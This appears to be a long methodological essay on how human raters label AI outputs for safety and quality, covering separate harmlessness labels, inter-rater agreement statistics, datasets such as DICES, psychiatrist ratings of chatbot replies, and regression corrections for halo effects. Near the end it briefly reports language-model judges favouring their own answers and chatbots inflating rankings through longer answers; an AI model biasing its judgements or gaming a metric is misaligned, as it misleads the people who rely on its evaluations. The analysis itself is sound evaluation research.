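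Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that separate questions spare crowdworkers from confusion about the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A simpler explanation for the lower agreement on a single preference is that raters may have different priorities. Suppose two raters agree that answer A is more helpful and answer B is safer, but one cares more about helpfulness and the other about safety. They agree on both separate questions and disagree on the overall one, even though neither is confused.

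Even if raters agreed closely on safety, quality could still have influenced their safety labels, since they might all find polished answers less threatening.

The advantage of separate questions is also no larger than the difference between two datasets that both used them. The BeaverTails figures, 62.39% for helpfulness and 60.91% for harmlessness, are close to the 61.65% that Dai and colleagues obtained for a single preference. Raters in the two projects judged different answers, so this isn't a fair test of the method, but it is a reason not to conclude much from a gap of five to seven points.

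In early discussions with the annotation team, Dai and colleagues learned that crowdworkers may struggle to understand preferences that researchers have "artificially decoupled", so they wrote two guides. This difficulty fits poorly with Dai and colleagues' claim about confusion and gives some support to the doubts of Wang and colleagues, although raters who struggle at the start of a project may still learn the distinction.

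### Why developers want separate labels anyway

Separate labels are useful in training even if raters produce them imperfectly. A rater who gives one overall preference has to weigh helpfulness against risk. With two labels, the developer can decide later how to weigh them and do so consistently.

Dai and colleagues trained two models on the labels. A reward model gives each answer a score *R* for helpfulness, and a cost model gives it a score *C* for harm, where a cost above zero means that the answer is unsafe. They then trained a chatbot to make the average reward, *J*<sub>R</sub>, as high as possible while keeping the average cost, *J*<sub>C</sub>, at or below zero. In practice, the algorithm searches for

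min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>λ≥0</sub> [−*J*<sub>R</sub>(θ) + λ*J*<sub>C</sub>(θ)]

where θ stands for the chatbot's parameters and λ is the weight on harm. If the chatbot's answers are too harmful on average, λ rises and training concentrates on reducing the cost. Once they are safe enough, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. (*J*<sub>C</sub> also includes a constant that makes the limit stricter or looser.)

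After three rounds of training, the share of answers to the researchers' test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the answers also became more helpful. Meta's Llama 2, also from 2023, used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety too. Dai and colleagues object that Llama 2's approach requires someone to set the balance between the two by hand.

Ji and colleagues tried to measure how much of the improvement came from separate labels. They trained one chatbot on separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness and another on rankings that combined the two, then had GPT-4 compare both with the original Alpaca-7B. The chatbot trained on separate rankings won 85.57% of comparisons on helpfulness and 82.57% on harmlessness, compared with 65.07% and 68.64% for the other. Separate labels may well have helped, but the comparison does not isolate their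 effect, because the two chatbots also had different training algorithms and only the first was trained with the yes-or-no safety labels.

The instructions for the language model judge also mixed safety with helpfulness. Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to score harmlessness, but told it that an answer that already meets the safety criteria "has to try to bring more helpful information". A safe, helpful answer could therefore score higher on harmlessness than a safe, unhelpful one, so part of a chatbot's measured gain in harmlessness might be a gain in helpfulness.

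### The missing comparison, and practice since 2025

None of these schemes varied quality while holding harm fixed. A study that did so would need a dangerous answer and a harmless one, each in a polished and a clumsy version with the same content. One group of raters would judge safety and quality together, and another would judge safety alone. If asking separately works, polish should affect the second group's safety ratings less. Without such a comparison, the agreement figures show that raters can give different answers about safety and quality and sometimes agree with each other, but not that safety ratings stay the same when only quality changes.

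BeaverTails and Safe RLHF relied on crowdworkers and a small model now far out of date. Newer methods, such as the one Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2025, keep the separate scores but have machines do much of the scoring. Google DeepMind's 2026 model cards come closer to using separate groups, since specialists test for child safety while visual quality scores come from comparing pictures.

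Because OpenAI's method multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, any effect of writing quality on the safety score also changes how much helpfulness counts. Suppose better writing correctly raises an answer's helpfulness score from 0.6 to 0.8, while its true safety stays at 0.5. The reward should rise from 0.30 to 0.40. If the better writing also leads the grader to score safety at 0.6, the reward rises to 0.48, and nearly half of the increase is an error.

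## What agreement between raters shows about separation

High agreement between raters shows that they apply a similar standard, but it can't by itself show that their safety labels are only about safety. If output quality influences all the raters in the same way, they will agree just as closely. Researchers often report agreement as evidence that their labels are good, and BeaverTails and Safe RLHF do so for their separate safety and helpfulness labels.

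### Five measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, *p*<sub>o</sub>, the share of outputs that two raters label the same way. It does not correct for agreement by chance. If two raters each label 98% of outputs safe at random, they will agree on about 96% of outputs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, in the same proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

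Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement. For a safe/unsafe label, *p*<sub>e</sub> = 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of outputs marked unsafe, averaged over the two raters. As unsafe outputs become rarer, this estimate falls towards 0, while kappa's estimate rises towards 1.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

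*D*<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement between raters on the same output, and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement that would remain after shuffling everyone's scores together. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat a 1 and a 5 as a bigger disagreement than a 1 and a 2.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the outputs:

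ICC = σ²<sub>outputs</sub> / (σ²<sub>outputs</sub> + σ²<sub>raters</sub> + σ²<sub>error</sub>)

The term σ²<sub>raters</sub> is the variation in how strict raters are on average, and σ²<sub>error</sub> is all remaining variation. This version of the ICC applies to a single rater's score. For the average of *k* raters' scores, the last two terms are divided by *k*, so the ICC is higher.

### When unsafe outputs are rare

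Suppose two raters label 1,000 outputs, and each marks 20 of them as unsafe (the figures are invented).

| | Rater 2: unsafe | Rater 2: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: unsafe | 5 | 15 |
| Rater 1: safe | 15 | 965 |

The two raters agree on 970 of 1,000 outputs, or 97%. By chance they would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.1%, so kappa is only about 0.23, and alpha is almost identical. AC1 is 0.97 because it uses a chance estimate of 3.9%.

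These results are consistent. The raters agree on nearly all the outputs, but of the 35 that at least one of them marked as unsafe, they agree on only 5. A safety test is meant to find unsafe outputs, so kappa is more useful here, though publishing the whole table would be better still.

Agreement between raters can differ widely on similar questions. In a study from Westminster City Council in London, *Generative Responsible AI Data Evaluation Schema (GRAIDES) for AI Assurance* (Knights, Conlan and colleagues, 2026), two people graded 118 conversations with a chatbot for the council's website. Their form had a quality question on "toxicity", meaning harmful or offensive language, and a safety question on "risky, harmful or toxic content". Alpha was at least 0.97 for the quality question and about 0.65 for the safety question. A few cases could explain the lower figure. If both graders flagged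 the same two conversations and one of them flagged two more, alpha would be 0.66, although they agreed on 116 of the 118.

### Perfect agreement on the wrong thing

The next table shows invented harm scores from 0 to 4 for four pictures. The bad drawing doesn't add to the harm, so a correct rater would give both pictures in a pair the same score.

| Picture | Correct score | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D |
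|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, well drawn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, badly drawn | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Violent, well drawn | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Violent, badly drawn | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Raters A and B agree on all four pictures, but both are wrong about two of them. Rater C is right about all four and so agrees with A and B on only two. Carelessness doesn't explain the disagreement, because each rater follows a fixed rule and would give the same scores again. They differ only in how much weight they give to bad drawing. A project manager who selected raters for high agreement would keep A and B and drop C.

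In the earlier model of safety labels, if quality has no effect on the harm itself, two raters' scores for the same output differ by (β₁ − β₂)*q*, plus error, where β₁ and β₂ are the raters' carry-over. Agreement therefore depends on whether the raters have the same carry-over. If they do, it cancels out, however large it is.

Agreement can rise when quality affects every rater's safety scores in the same way. Suppose differences in harmful content produce a variance of 1 in the safety scores, random error also produces 1, and all raters are equally strict. The ICC is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. If every rater also marks down ugly pictures to the same degree, and this adds 0.5 to the variance between outputs, the ICC rises to 1.5/2.5 = 0.60. An instruction that stopped raters from doing this would improve the labels but lower the ICC back to 0.50.

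Simplifying the scale can also hide the problem. If an analyst counts scores of 2 or more as unsafe, raters C and D agree on all four pictures, even though quality still influences D's scores.

Agreement between raters is more informative when researchers compare it with the correlation between one rater's scores on different criteria. In *RankME*, this comparison showed that much of the link between naturalness and quality scores came from the raters. A safety study could make the same comparison if it collected both safety and quality scores.

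### A hundred raters for every conversation

Most datasets have three to five ratings per output, too few to show how opinion is divided. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, recruited 123 people in the United States to each rate the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

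Raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. A single "yes" made the rating unsafe. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure. The single-yes rule may have added to the disagreement. If errors were independent, a rater who had a 2% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question would mark about 28% of harmless conversations as unsafe.

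Safety specialists also labelled every conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority vote in 34% of cases. The specialists said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The two groups had different standards, and adding more of the same raters would not have removed most of this gap, because a majority among 104 people is fairly stable.

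DICES also includes a set of 990 conversations rated by people in India and the United States. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) analysed 40 ratings for each conversation. In about a quarter of the conversations, safe and unsafe each received 15 to 25 votes. When raters split 20 to 20 on a conversation, the majority verdict of a three-person panel depends on who is on it.

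Some raters were also inconsistent with themselves. Nineteen took part again four months later, and eleven of them changed at least ten answers, including one who changed 3,199. This inconsistency limits how closely raters can be expected to agree with each other. The paper doesn't give these counts as percentages, so it is unclear how unreliable a typical rater was.

Disagreement also varied between groups. In the set of 990, American raters agreed with each other more than Indian raters did, and women agreed with each other more than men did. Among the 104 American raters of the smaller set, which ethnic group agreed most depended on the statistic used. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. The worked example above suggests one possible reason, since a group that nearly always answers "safe"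 will appear to agree strongly on a measure that doesn't correct for chance.

None of this shows whether quality influenced the labels, because DICES has no quality score. The closest substitute is the form's opening question, which asks whether the conversation is in English, comprehensible and on a familiar topic. An analyst could check whether raters more often marked conversations as unsafe when they found them hard to follow. Aroyo and colleagues do not report this comparison in the DICES paper.

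### Scores that rise with severity

Raters can see the same harm and still give different scores. One person may save the top score for extreme gore, while another gives it to anything unpleasant. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, tried to separate how raters perceive harm from how they use the scale. They assume that each output has an underlying severity, and that each rater perceives it in their own way and then converts that perception into a score.

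Nobody can observe severity directly, so the researchers compared each group's scores with a safe/unsafe reference. For the DIVE images, they used either the policy-trained raters' labels or the judgements of the rest of the crowd. They calculated two measures, both ranging from 0 to 1.

*Monotonic precision area* measures whether each higher score means a greater chance of harm. Suppose the reference marks as unsafe 10% of the images a rater scores 0, 30% of those scored 1, 2 or 3, and 80% of those scored 4. The three middle scores indicate the same chance of harm, and the measure is 0.47. It would be 1 if the reference marked as unsafe none of the images scored 0 to 2 and all of those scored 3 or 4.

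*Weighted recall area* measures whether a rater can tell unsafe images from safe ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. A rater who uses only the scores 0 and 4 can do well on this measure.

The groups that appeared least responsive to severity varied with the reference. When Mishra and colleagues used the policy-trained raters as the reference, Latinx and East Asian groups had the lowest monotonic precision, although they distinguished safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. When they used the crowd, Black groups had the lowest values on both measures. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the written guidelines may cover harms to marginalised groups that the crowd as a whole overlooks. They warn against using the measures to exclude any group.

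A low value therefore shows that raters differ from the reference, not that they are wrong. If most of the crowd treated distorted pictures as harmful, a rater who ignored distortion would score lower when compared with the crowd. The model also assumes that severity has a single dimension, and it does not represent quality separately. Mishra and colleagues note that analysts could apply the measures to several dimensions if raters scored each one.

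### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

Unlike DICES and DIVE, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports detailed safety and quality scores from the same people. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to messages written as if from people with mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 wrote 90 replies each, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written which. Before starting, they spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising with it.

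The rubric has two safety items and six quality items, each scored from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). On the safety items, 5 means no foreseeable harm and no likelihood of harm.

| Item | Kind | ICC | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of potential harm | Safety | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | Safety | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Correctness | Quality | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
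| Relevance | Quality | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Active listening | Quality | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |
| Empathy and validation | Quality | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | Quality | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Actionability and encouragement | Quality | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, the usual cutoff for "poor" reliability, and the two safety items had lower ICCs than every quality item except boundaries. This may be partly because most replies seemed fairly safe. Psychiatrist C's average scores were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, so C can have seen few differences between replies, and an ICC is low when replies vary little. Kappa has the same problem when unsafe outputs are rare.

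Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest where mistakes are most dangerous. Scores differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.598 points for replies about suicide and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The figure for hallucinations, 0.602, was slightly higher than for suicide. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but is only about a seventh of a point, and the figures seem to pool all eight items, so they don't isolate disagreement about safety. The ten most disputed replies support the claim more clearly, as seven of them concerned suicide or self-harm.

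Jafari and colleagues don't report how the safety scores correlated with the quality scores, so the evidence on whether the two moved together is indirect. Going by the rubric, psychiatrist C rated the replies safer than the other two raters did, but also gave the lowest scores on five of the six quality items. Psychiatrist C therefore seems able to judge a reply both harmless and poor.

In their results, Jafari and colleagues treat C's high harm scores as meaning more harm and conclude that C found the replies both more dangerous and less adequate. This contradicts their rubric, which the psychiatrists saw beside every reply and in which higher scores mean less harm. It would also mean that C thought the average reply was close to causing death or irreversible harm. The rubric's direction is much more plausible, and on that reading C found the replies safer but less adequate.

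However, averages can't show whether C separated safety from quality, because C could have given high safety scores overall and still lowered them slightly for each badly written reply. The researchers have released the ratings, so anyone can calculate the correlation between safety and quality scores for each psychiatrist.

The scores for severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.914, far more closely than psychiatrists agreed with each other on either item. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists relied on one overall sense of risk. The rubric probably contributed to the correlation, because a reply with no harmful content gets a 5 on both items. The rubric also ties quality to safety by giving the lowest correctness score to a false statement that "directly risks harm". A psychiatrist who followed it exactly would therefore give some dangerous replies low marks for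 both quality and safety.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different ideas of harm. A began by asking of each reply, "could this hurt someone?" B worried about a reply "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat", and C said that the harm was often a missed chance to direct someone to help. B saw a lack of warmth as a safety problem because a person in crisis may stop looking for help. In such cases harm really does depend on quality, and consistent with this, B gave the lowest safety scores. A and B could separate safety from quality equally well and still disagree about where the boundary lies.

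### Where disagreement comes from

These cases suggest splitting a score into parts. If *S*<sub>ij</sub> is the score that rater *j* gives to output *i*, then

*S*<sub>ij</sub> = *s*<sub>i</sub> + *a*<sub>j</sub> + *d*<sub>ij</sub> + *e*<sub>ij</sub>

where *s*<sub>i</sub> is the level that raters share for that output, *a*<sub>j</sub> is the rater's general severity, *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the rater's particular view of that output, and *e*<sub>ij</sub> is chance.

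Rater severity is the easiest part to estimate, because an analyst can compare raters' averages if everyone rates the same outputs. The psychiatrists' scores for boundaries are an extreme example. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, because few of them reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Psychiatrist A accepted a reply if it didn't pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4.

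Krippendorff's alpha for this item was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues describe as one rater scoring high when the others scored low. But rater C's scores hardly varied, so the negative value more likely reflects a constant gap between the raters. Alpha's chance baseline shuffles all the scores together and so sometimes pairs two of C's 2s, which agree. The real comparisons always pair C with another rater, so they show more disagreement than the baseline.

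Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion would not resolve such differences, because each standard is clinically defensible. For boundaries, the rubric could have helped more than they suggest. It requires a "clear role statement" for a 4, and a note defining this as an explicit reminder would probably have brought the scores closer together. Adding that note would have been a policy decision to adopt C's standard, since A's score was not a mistake. According to Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference also split almost evenly when the researchers polled them about safety, empathy and correctness, though the article gives no figures for the split.

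Researchers can estimate how much disagreement is due to chance by asking the same people again, as in the study of 990 conversations. The remaining disagreement comes from ambiguity in the output and differences in what raters count as harm, either of which can produce a 20–20 split. If the same 20 people say "unsafe" whenever a chatbot discusses politics, they probably define harm more broadly than the others. If different people say "unsafe" each time, the conversations are more likely to be ambiguous.

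Carry-over has no separate part. Any carry-over that all raters share goes into *s*<sub>i</sub>, where it looks like agreement about harm. Differences in carry-over between raters go partly into *d*<sub>ij</sub> and partly into *a*<sub>j</sub>. In the invented table, A's average harm score is 2 and C's is 1, so A seems more severe, but they give identical scores to the well-drawn pictures. Subtracting each rater's average would make A look too lenient on those pictures without removing the effect of bad drawing. Multilevel models can estimate the parts together, but they also need a measure of quality to identify carry-over.

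### How many raters are enough

With a fixed budget, a researcher has to choose between more outputs and more raters for each output. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice to find how many ratings it takes to show reliably that one AI model's labels match people's more closely than another's.

The simulation works as follows:

1. The researchers fit a statistical distribution to a real dataset, such as DICES, so that each simulated output has its own probability of each answer.
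2. They draw *K* human ratings for each of *N* outputs. Model A draws its answers with the same probabilities as the people, and model B's probabilities contain some random noise.
3. They repeat this 1,000 times for each combination of *N* and *K* and test whether model A's advantage is statistically significant.

The best number of raters per conversation depends on how the models are compared. For DICES, with a noise level of 30%, comparing majority votes took at least 1,000 ratings and worked best with one rater per conversation. Comparing the full spread of answers, using a measure called total variation, took only 500 ratings but worked best with 80 raters per conversation. Extra raters give more information about how answers are split, which total variation uses and majority votes discard.

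However, 500 ratings at 80 per conversation cover only about six conversations. Six draws from a distribution may be enough in the simulation, but six real conversations can't cover slurs, medical advice, politics and everything else a safety test should include. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their results by collecting new data, which was beyond their budget.

The 2025 simulation also treats each rating as if it came from a new person, but in practice a strict rater is strict about every output. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) kept track of raters by resampling real people together with their answers. For a measure based on the average difference between distributions of answers, the best number of raters per DICES conversation rose from 40 to 100. With the noise reduced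 to 20%, majority votes could not separate the two models at any budget up to 50,000 ratings, whereas 25,000 had seemed enough when the researchers ignored who gave each rating.

Both results suggest that the usual three to five raters are too few for studying disagreement. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) likewise found that even five to ten raters were not enough for many common measures (*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*). Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten raters.

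Adding raters reduces random error but not carry-over that the raters share. Suppose individual harm scores vary with a standard deviation of 1, and raters add half a point on average to the harm scores of badly drawn pictures. The standard error of the mean score is 0.45 with 5 raters and 0.10 with 100, but the half-point bias remains in both cases. The simulations can't detect this bias because they treat the human ratings as the truth. Model A counts as perfect because its answers match people's, so if people mark ugly pictures as unsafe, Model A also does and still counts as perfect.

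## Separating safety from quality in the analysis of the labels

Adding raters can't remove a bias they all share, so any correction needs information beyond the safety labels. Wang and colleagues left the remedy to "the analysis of labels" but did not test a method. Several methods exist, most of them older than generative AI. Analysts can compare one rater's safety and quality scores with safety and quality scores from two different raters, hold quality constant in a regression, or estimate how much weight each rater gives to quality. If they can still collect ratings, they can also deliberately change the quality of an output. All these methods need some measure of quality, which neither DIVE nor DICES has.

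### One rater's two scores or two raters' scores

If safety and quality scores are more closely related when they come from the same rater than when they come from different raters, something about the rater probably links them. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, used this logic to build a general test for psychology. They argued that every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it, and that researchers can separate the two only by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods.

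One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Students' ratings of their peers' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. When a word-association test measured one of the traits instead, the correlation was only 0.14 or 0.06, depending on which trait the test measured. The test was unreliable, which lowers any correlation, but the standard correction for unreliability raises these figures only to about 0.30 and 0.11, while it raises the correlation between the two peer ratings to 0.91. Most of the apparent link between courtesy and honesty seems to have come from the students doing the rating.

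Campbell and Fiske suggest that each rater can count as a separate method. With safety and quality as the traits, the procedure for AI outputs would be:

1. Have at least two raters score every output for both safety and quality.
2. Subtract each rater's average on each question, so that general generosity doesn't create a correlation.
3. Correlate each rater's safety scores with the same rater's quality scores.
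4. Correlate each rater's safety scores with another rater's quality scores for the same outputs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that higher scores mean safer and better, and that the correlation between safety and quality scores is 0.50 within raters and 0.30 across raters. The gap of 0.20 suggests that two-fifths of the within-rater correlation arises only when one person gives both scores. For example, a rater may dislike a particular picture and mark it down on both questions, while other raters do not.

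Some of the gap may reflect real differences between raters rather than mistakes. DIVE asks raters how harmful they personally find an image. A rater who is upset by melted faces can truthfully give an image of them bad scores for both harm and quality, while a rater who doesn't mind them gives it better scores for both. Each rater's harm scores will then correlate more with their own quality scores than with the other rater's.

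Measurement error also complicates the comparison. Suppose that only half of the variation in a single rater's scores, on either question, reflects something other raters also see. A correlation of 0.30 between one rater's safety scores and another's quality scores then corresponds to 0.60 between the averages of two very large panels, because 0.30 / √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.60. With ten people rating safety and another ten rating quality, the averages would correlate at about 0.55. An analyst who compared this with the 0.50 for individual raters might conclude that there was no halo effect. Campbell and Fiske attribute a difference between such correlations to the method only if they assume that the scores are about equally reliable.

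Single ratings of AI images can be very unreliable. Rastogi and colleagues report an overall reliability of 0.24 for the harm scores in DIVE. If quality scores were no more reliable, one rater's harm score and another's quality score would correlate at no more than about 0.24, however closely harm and quality were related. A low correlation across raters is therefore weak evidence that people judge harm and quality separately.

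The remaining 0.30 isn't free of carry-over either. If everyone marks distorted pictures as less safe, one rater's safety scores will correlate with another's quality scores, and the split-rater correlation will include this shared error. It will also include real dependence between safety and quality, and any tendency for dangerous subjects to be harder to draw. Campbell and Fiske recognised that when two methods share a bias, every correlation between them rises. Two people with similar tastes aren't independent methods. An automatic measure of blur would be more independent of a human safety rater, although it would miss errors such as a fifth leg.

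Research on job performance suggests how large the effect of using one rater can be. In *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) combined studies from 90 years and estimated that halo inflated the correlations between different aspects of performance by 33% when supervisors gave both ratings and by 63% when colleagues did. In the invented example, the increase from 0.30 to 0.50 is 67%, before any correction for measurement error. The study's figures are for ratings of people's work, so they don't predict the size of the effect for AI safety ratings.

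### Holding quality constant

Covariate adjustment estimates what the harm scores would have been if all outputs had been equally good. The analyst needs a harm score and a quality score for each output, and a record of which model produced it. A regression then estimates how much the harm score changes when the quality score rises by one point among outputs from the same model. The analyst can use this slope to adjust each model's average harm score to a common level of quality, then compare the adjusted averages.

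Suppose that raters score harm from 0 to 4 and quality from 1 to 5. An old image model has an average harm score of 1.00 and an average quality of 2. A new one has a harm score of 0.80 and a quality of 4, so it looks safer. Within each model, the harm score falls by 0.20 for every extra point of quality. To compare both at a quality of 3, the analyst calculates

adjusted harm = average harm − *b* × (average quality − 3)

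where *b* is the slope of −0.20. The old model's score falls to 0.80 and the new model's rises to 1.00, so their order reverses.

Whether the reversal is correct depends on why the slope exists. In the earlier model of safety labels, the slope is the sum of real dependence (*γ*) and carry-over (*β*), as long as content doesn't vary with quality. A correct analysis would remove only carry-over:

| What the slope of −0.20 consists of | True harm, old model | True harm, new model | Safer model |
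|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over only | 0.80 | 1.00 | Old |
| Half carry-over, half real dependence | 0.90 | 0.90 | Neither |
| Real dependence only | 1.00 | 0.80 | New |

The ratings are identical in every row. If distorted pictures do no harm, the adjustment reveals that the new model produces more harmful content. But if distorted faces distress people, the new model has reduced that distress, and the adjustment hides the improvement. The problem is clearer with medical advice, where comparing two chatbots as if they were equally accurate would leave out the wrong doses that make one of them dangerous.

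Errors in the quality scores weaken the adjustment. If half the variation in those scores is noise, the estimated slope in the example shrinks to about −0.10. Both models then get an adjusted score of 0.90, even if the whole slope was carry-over and the old model is safer. Averaging more quality ratings would reduce the noise. Raters who dislike violent pictures may also give them lower quality scores, and the adjustment would then remove some of the harm it was supposed to preserve. Using a separate group of quality raters would reduce this risk, though the violence could still affect their scores.

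The comparison also needs pictures of similar quality from both models. If the new model's worst picture is better than the old model's best, the regression has to extrapolate how raters would have judged pictures that neither model produced.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used the same kind of regression to test whether language models favour their own answers when acting as judges. A model that gives its own answers high scores may be biased, or it may write better answers. To tell these apart, they collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained people score each one on six criteria, such as completeness and factual correctness. They then predicted each judge's score from the human score, the judge's general leniency, and whether the judge or a related model had written the answer.

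In the researchers' illustration, people rate two answers at 0.50, but a judge model gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's. The estimated bias is the difference, 0.25. In the real data, the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The regression also allowed each judge's scores to vary more or less strongly with human-rated quality, which a single slope for all judges would not allow.

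The human scores were far from a perfect measure of quality. Agreement between the three people (Krippendorff's alpha) averaged 0.28, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. If people share a judge's bias towards a certain style, the regression will count that bias as real quality. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked their results by adding answer length to the regression and by replacing the human scores with another language model's. They left out potentially harmful prompts, so the study demonstrates the method but does not test for carry-over into safety labels.

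A change in ranking after adjustment can also be due to chance. Sunkavalli preregistered a test of whether adjusting for how strictly language models mark essays would change which model appeared to agree best with human markers. Across all 66 pairs of models, the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, well below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. If adjusting for quality changes which image model ranks as safer, the developer should run a similar test before announcing the new ranking.

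### The precedent from job appraisal

Psychologists had a related dispute in the 1980s about employers' ratings of their staff. In 1980, Frank Landy and three co-authors proposed a way to remove halo error, which occurs when a supervisor's general impression of a worker influences scores for specific qualities such as punctuality or knowledge. The supervisor's overall rating of the worker should capture that impression, so Landy's team adjusted for it using partial correlation, which measures how two scores are related after subtracting whatever a third score can predict. *Obtaining "Purer" or "Poorer" Criteria for Test Validation* (Nathan and Tippins, 1987) reports that Landy's team expected the adjusted ratings to be a "purer" standard for checking whether employment tests predict performance.

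Critics replied that good workers are often good at several things, so their overall rating contains valid information about each skill. *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982) argues that the method "inevitably removes some true score variance", or real differences in performance. It also objects to the implied assumption that specific scores should be unrelated to a person's overall performance. The same objection applies to safety ratings. If a picture is distressing because it is badly drawn, a low overall score reflects a real harm, and subtracting that score removes part of the harm from the safety score.

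Adjusting for an overall score can create a correlation between safety and quality where none existed. Suppose raters judge safety and quality perfectly, the two are unrelated, and each rater's overall score is the average of both. Among outputs with the same overall score, the safer ones must then be lower in quality, so the partial correlation between safety and quality is −1 even though the raters made no errors. An analyst should therefore not use an overall preference, such as a vote between two chatbots, as a substitute for a quality score.

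In *Statistical control of halo*, Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell (1982) replied to the methodological criticisms and suggested ways to estimate more accurately how strongly the specific ratings should correlate. This is the right thing to estimate, but doing so requires evidence from outside the ratings. The later synthesis by Viswesvaran and colleagues supports the critics. After controlling for halo and three other sources of error, they still found a general factor that accounted for 60% of the variance in job performance ratings. Subtracting the overall rating would probably have removed much of this real difference between workers.

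*Control of Halo Error. A Multiple Regression Approach* (1985) also warns that Landy's method may exclude true variance. The paper proposes treating halo as a suppressor variable in a multiple regression. A suppressor improves a prediction by cancelling irrelevant variation in another predictor, even if it predicts little by itself.

Applying this correction to AI outputs would require an independent measure of harm for at least some of them. The analyst would predict that measure from the averaged safety label and the quality score together. If raters mark ugly pictures as more harmful than they are, the quality score gets a weight that cancels the error. If ugly pictures really are as harmful as the raters say, and there are enough raters to make the averages precise, the weight is close to zero. Unlike ordinary covariate adjustment, this correction preserves any real relationship between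 quality and harm, because it predicts actual harm rather than harm at a given level of quality.

### Corrections for style and length

Chatbot rankings already use covariate adjustment, though for overall preference and not for safety. People often prefer long, neatly formatted answers, so a developer can improve a chatbot's rank by making it write more. Arena's style correction extends the Bradley–Terry model to

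P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *wx*))

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two chatbots, *x* is the difference in style between their answers, and *w* is how much that difference sways voters. In practice there are several style measures, including length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages, each with its own weight. The corrected ranking uses *a* and *b*, which describe how the chatbots would compare if their answers had the same style.

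AlpacaEval is an automated benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' answers with those of a fixed reference model. It corrects only for length, using a regression to estimate how often each chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. A chatbot that wins mainly by writing more therefore loses much of its advantage.

Both corrections date from 2024. Arena made its style correction the default for the text ranking in 2025. AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled score, but its usual reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, is far out of date as of late 2026.

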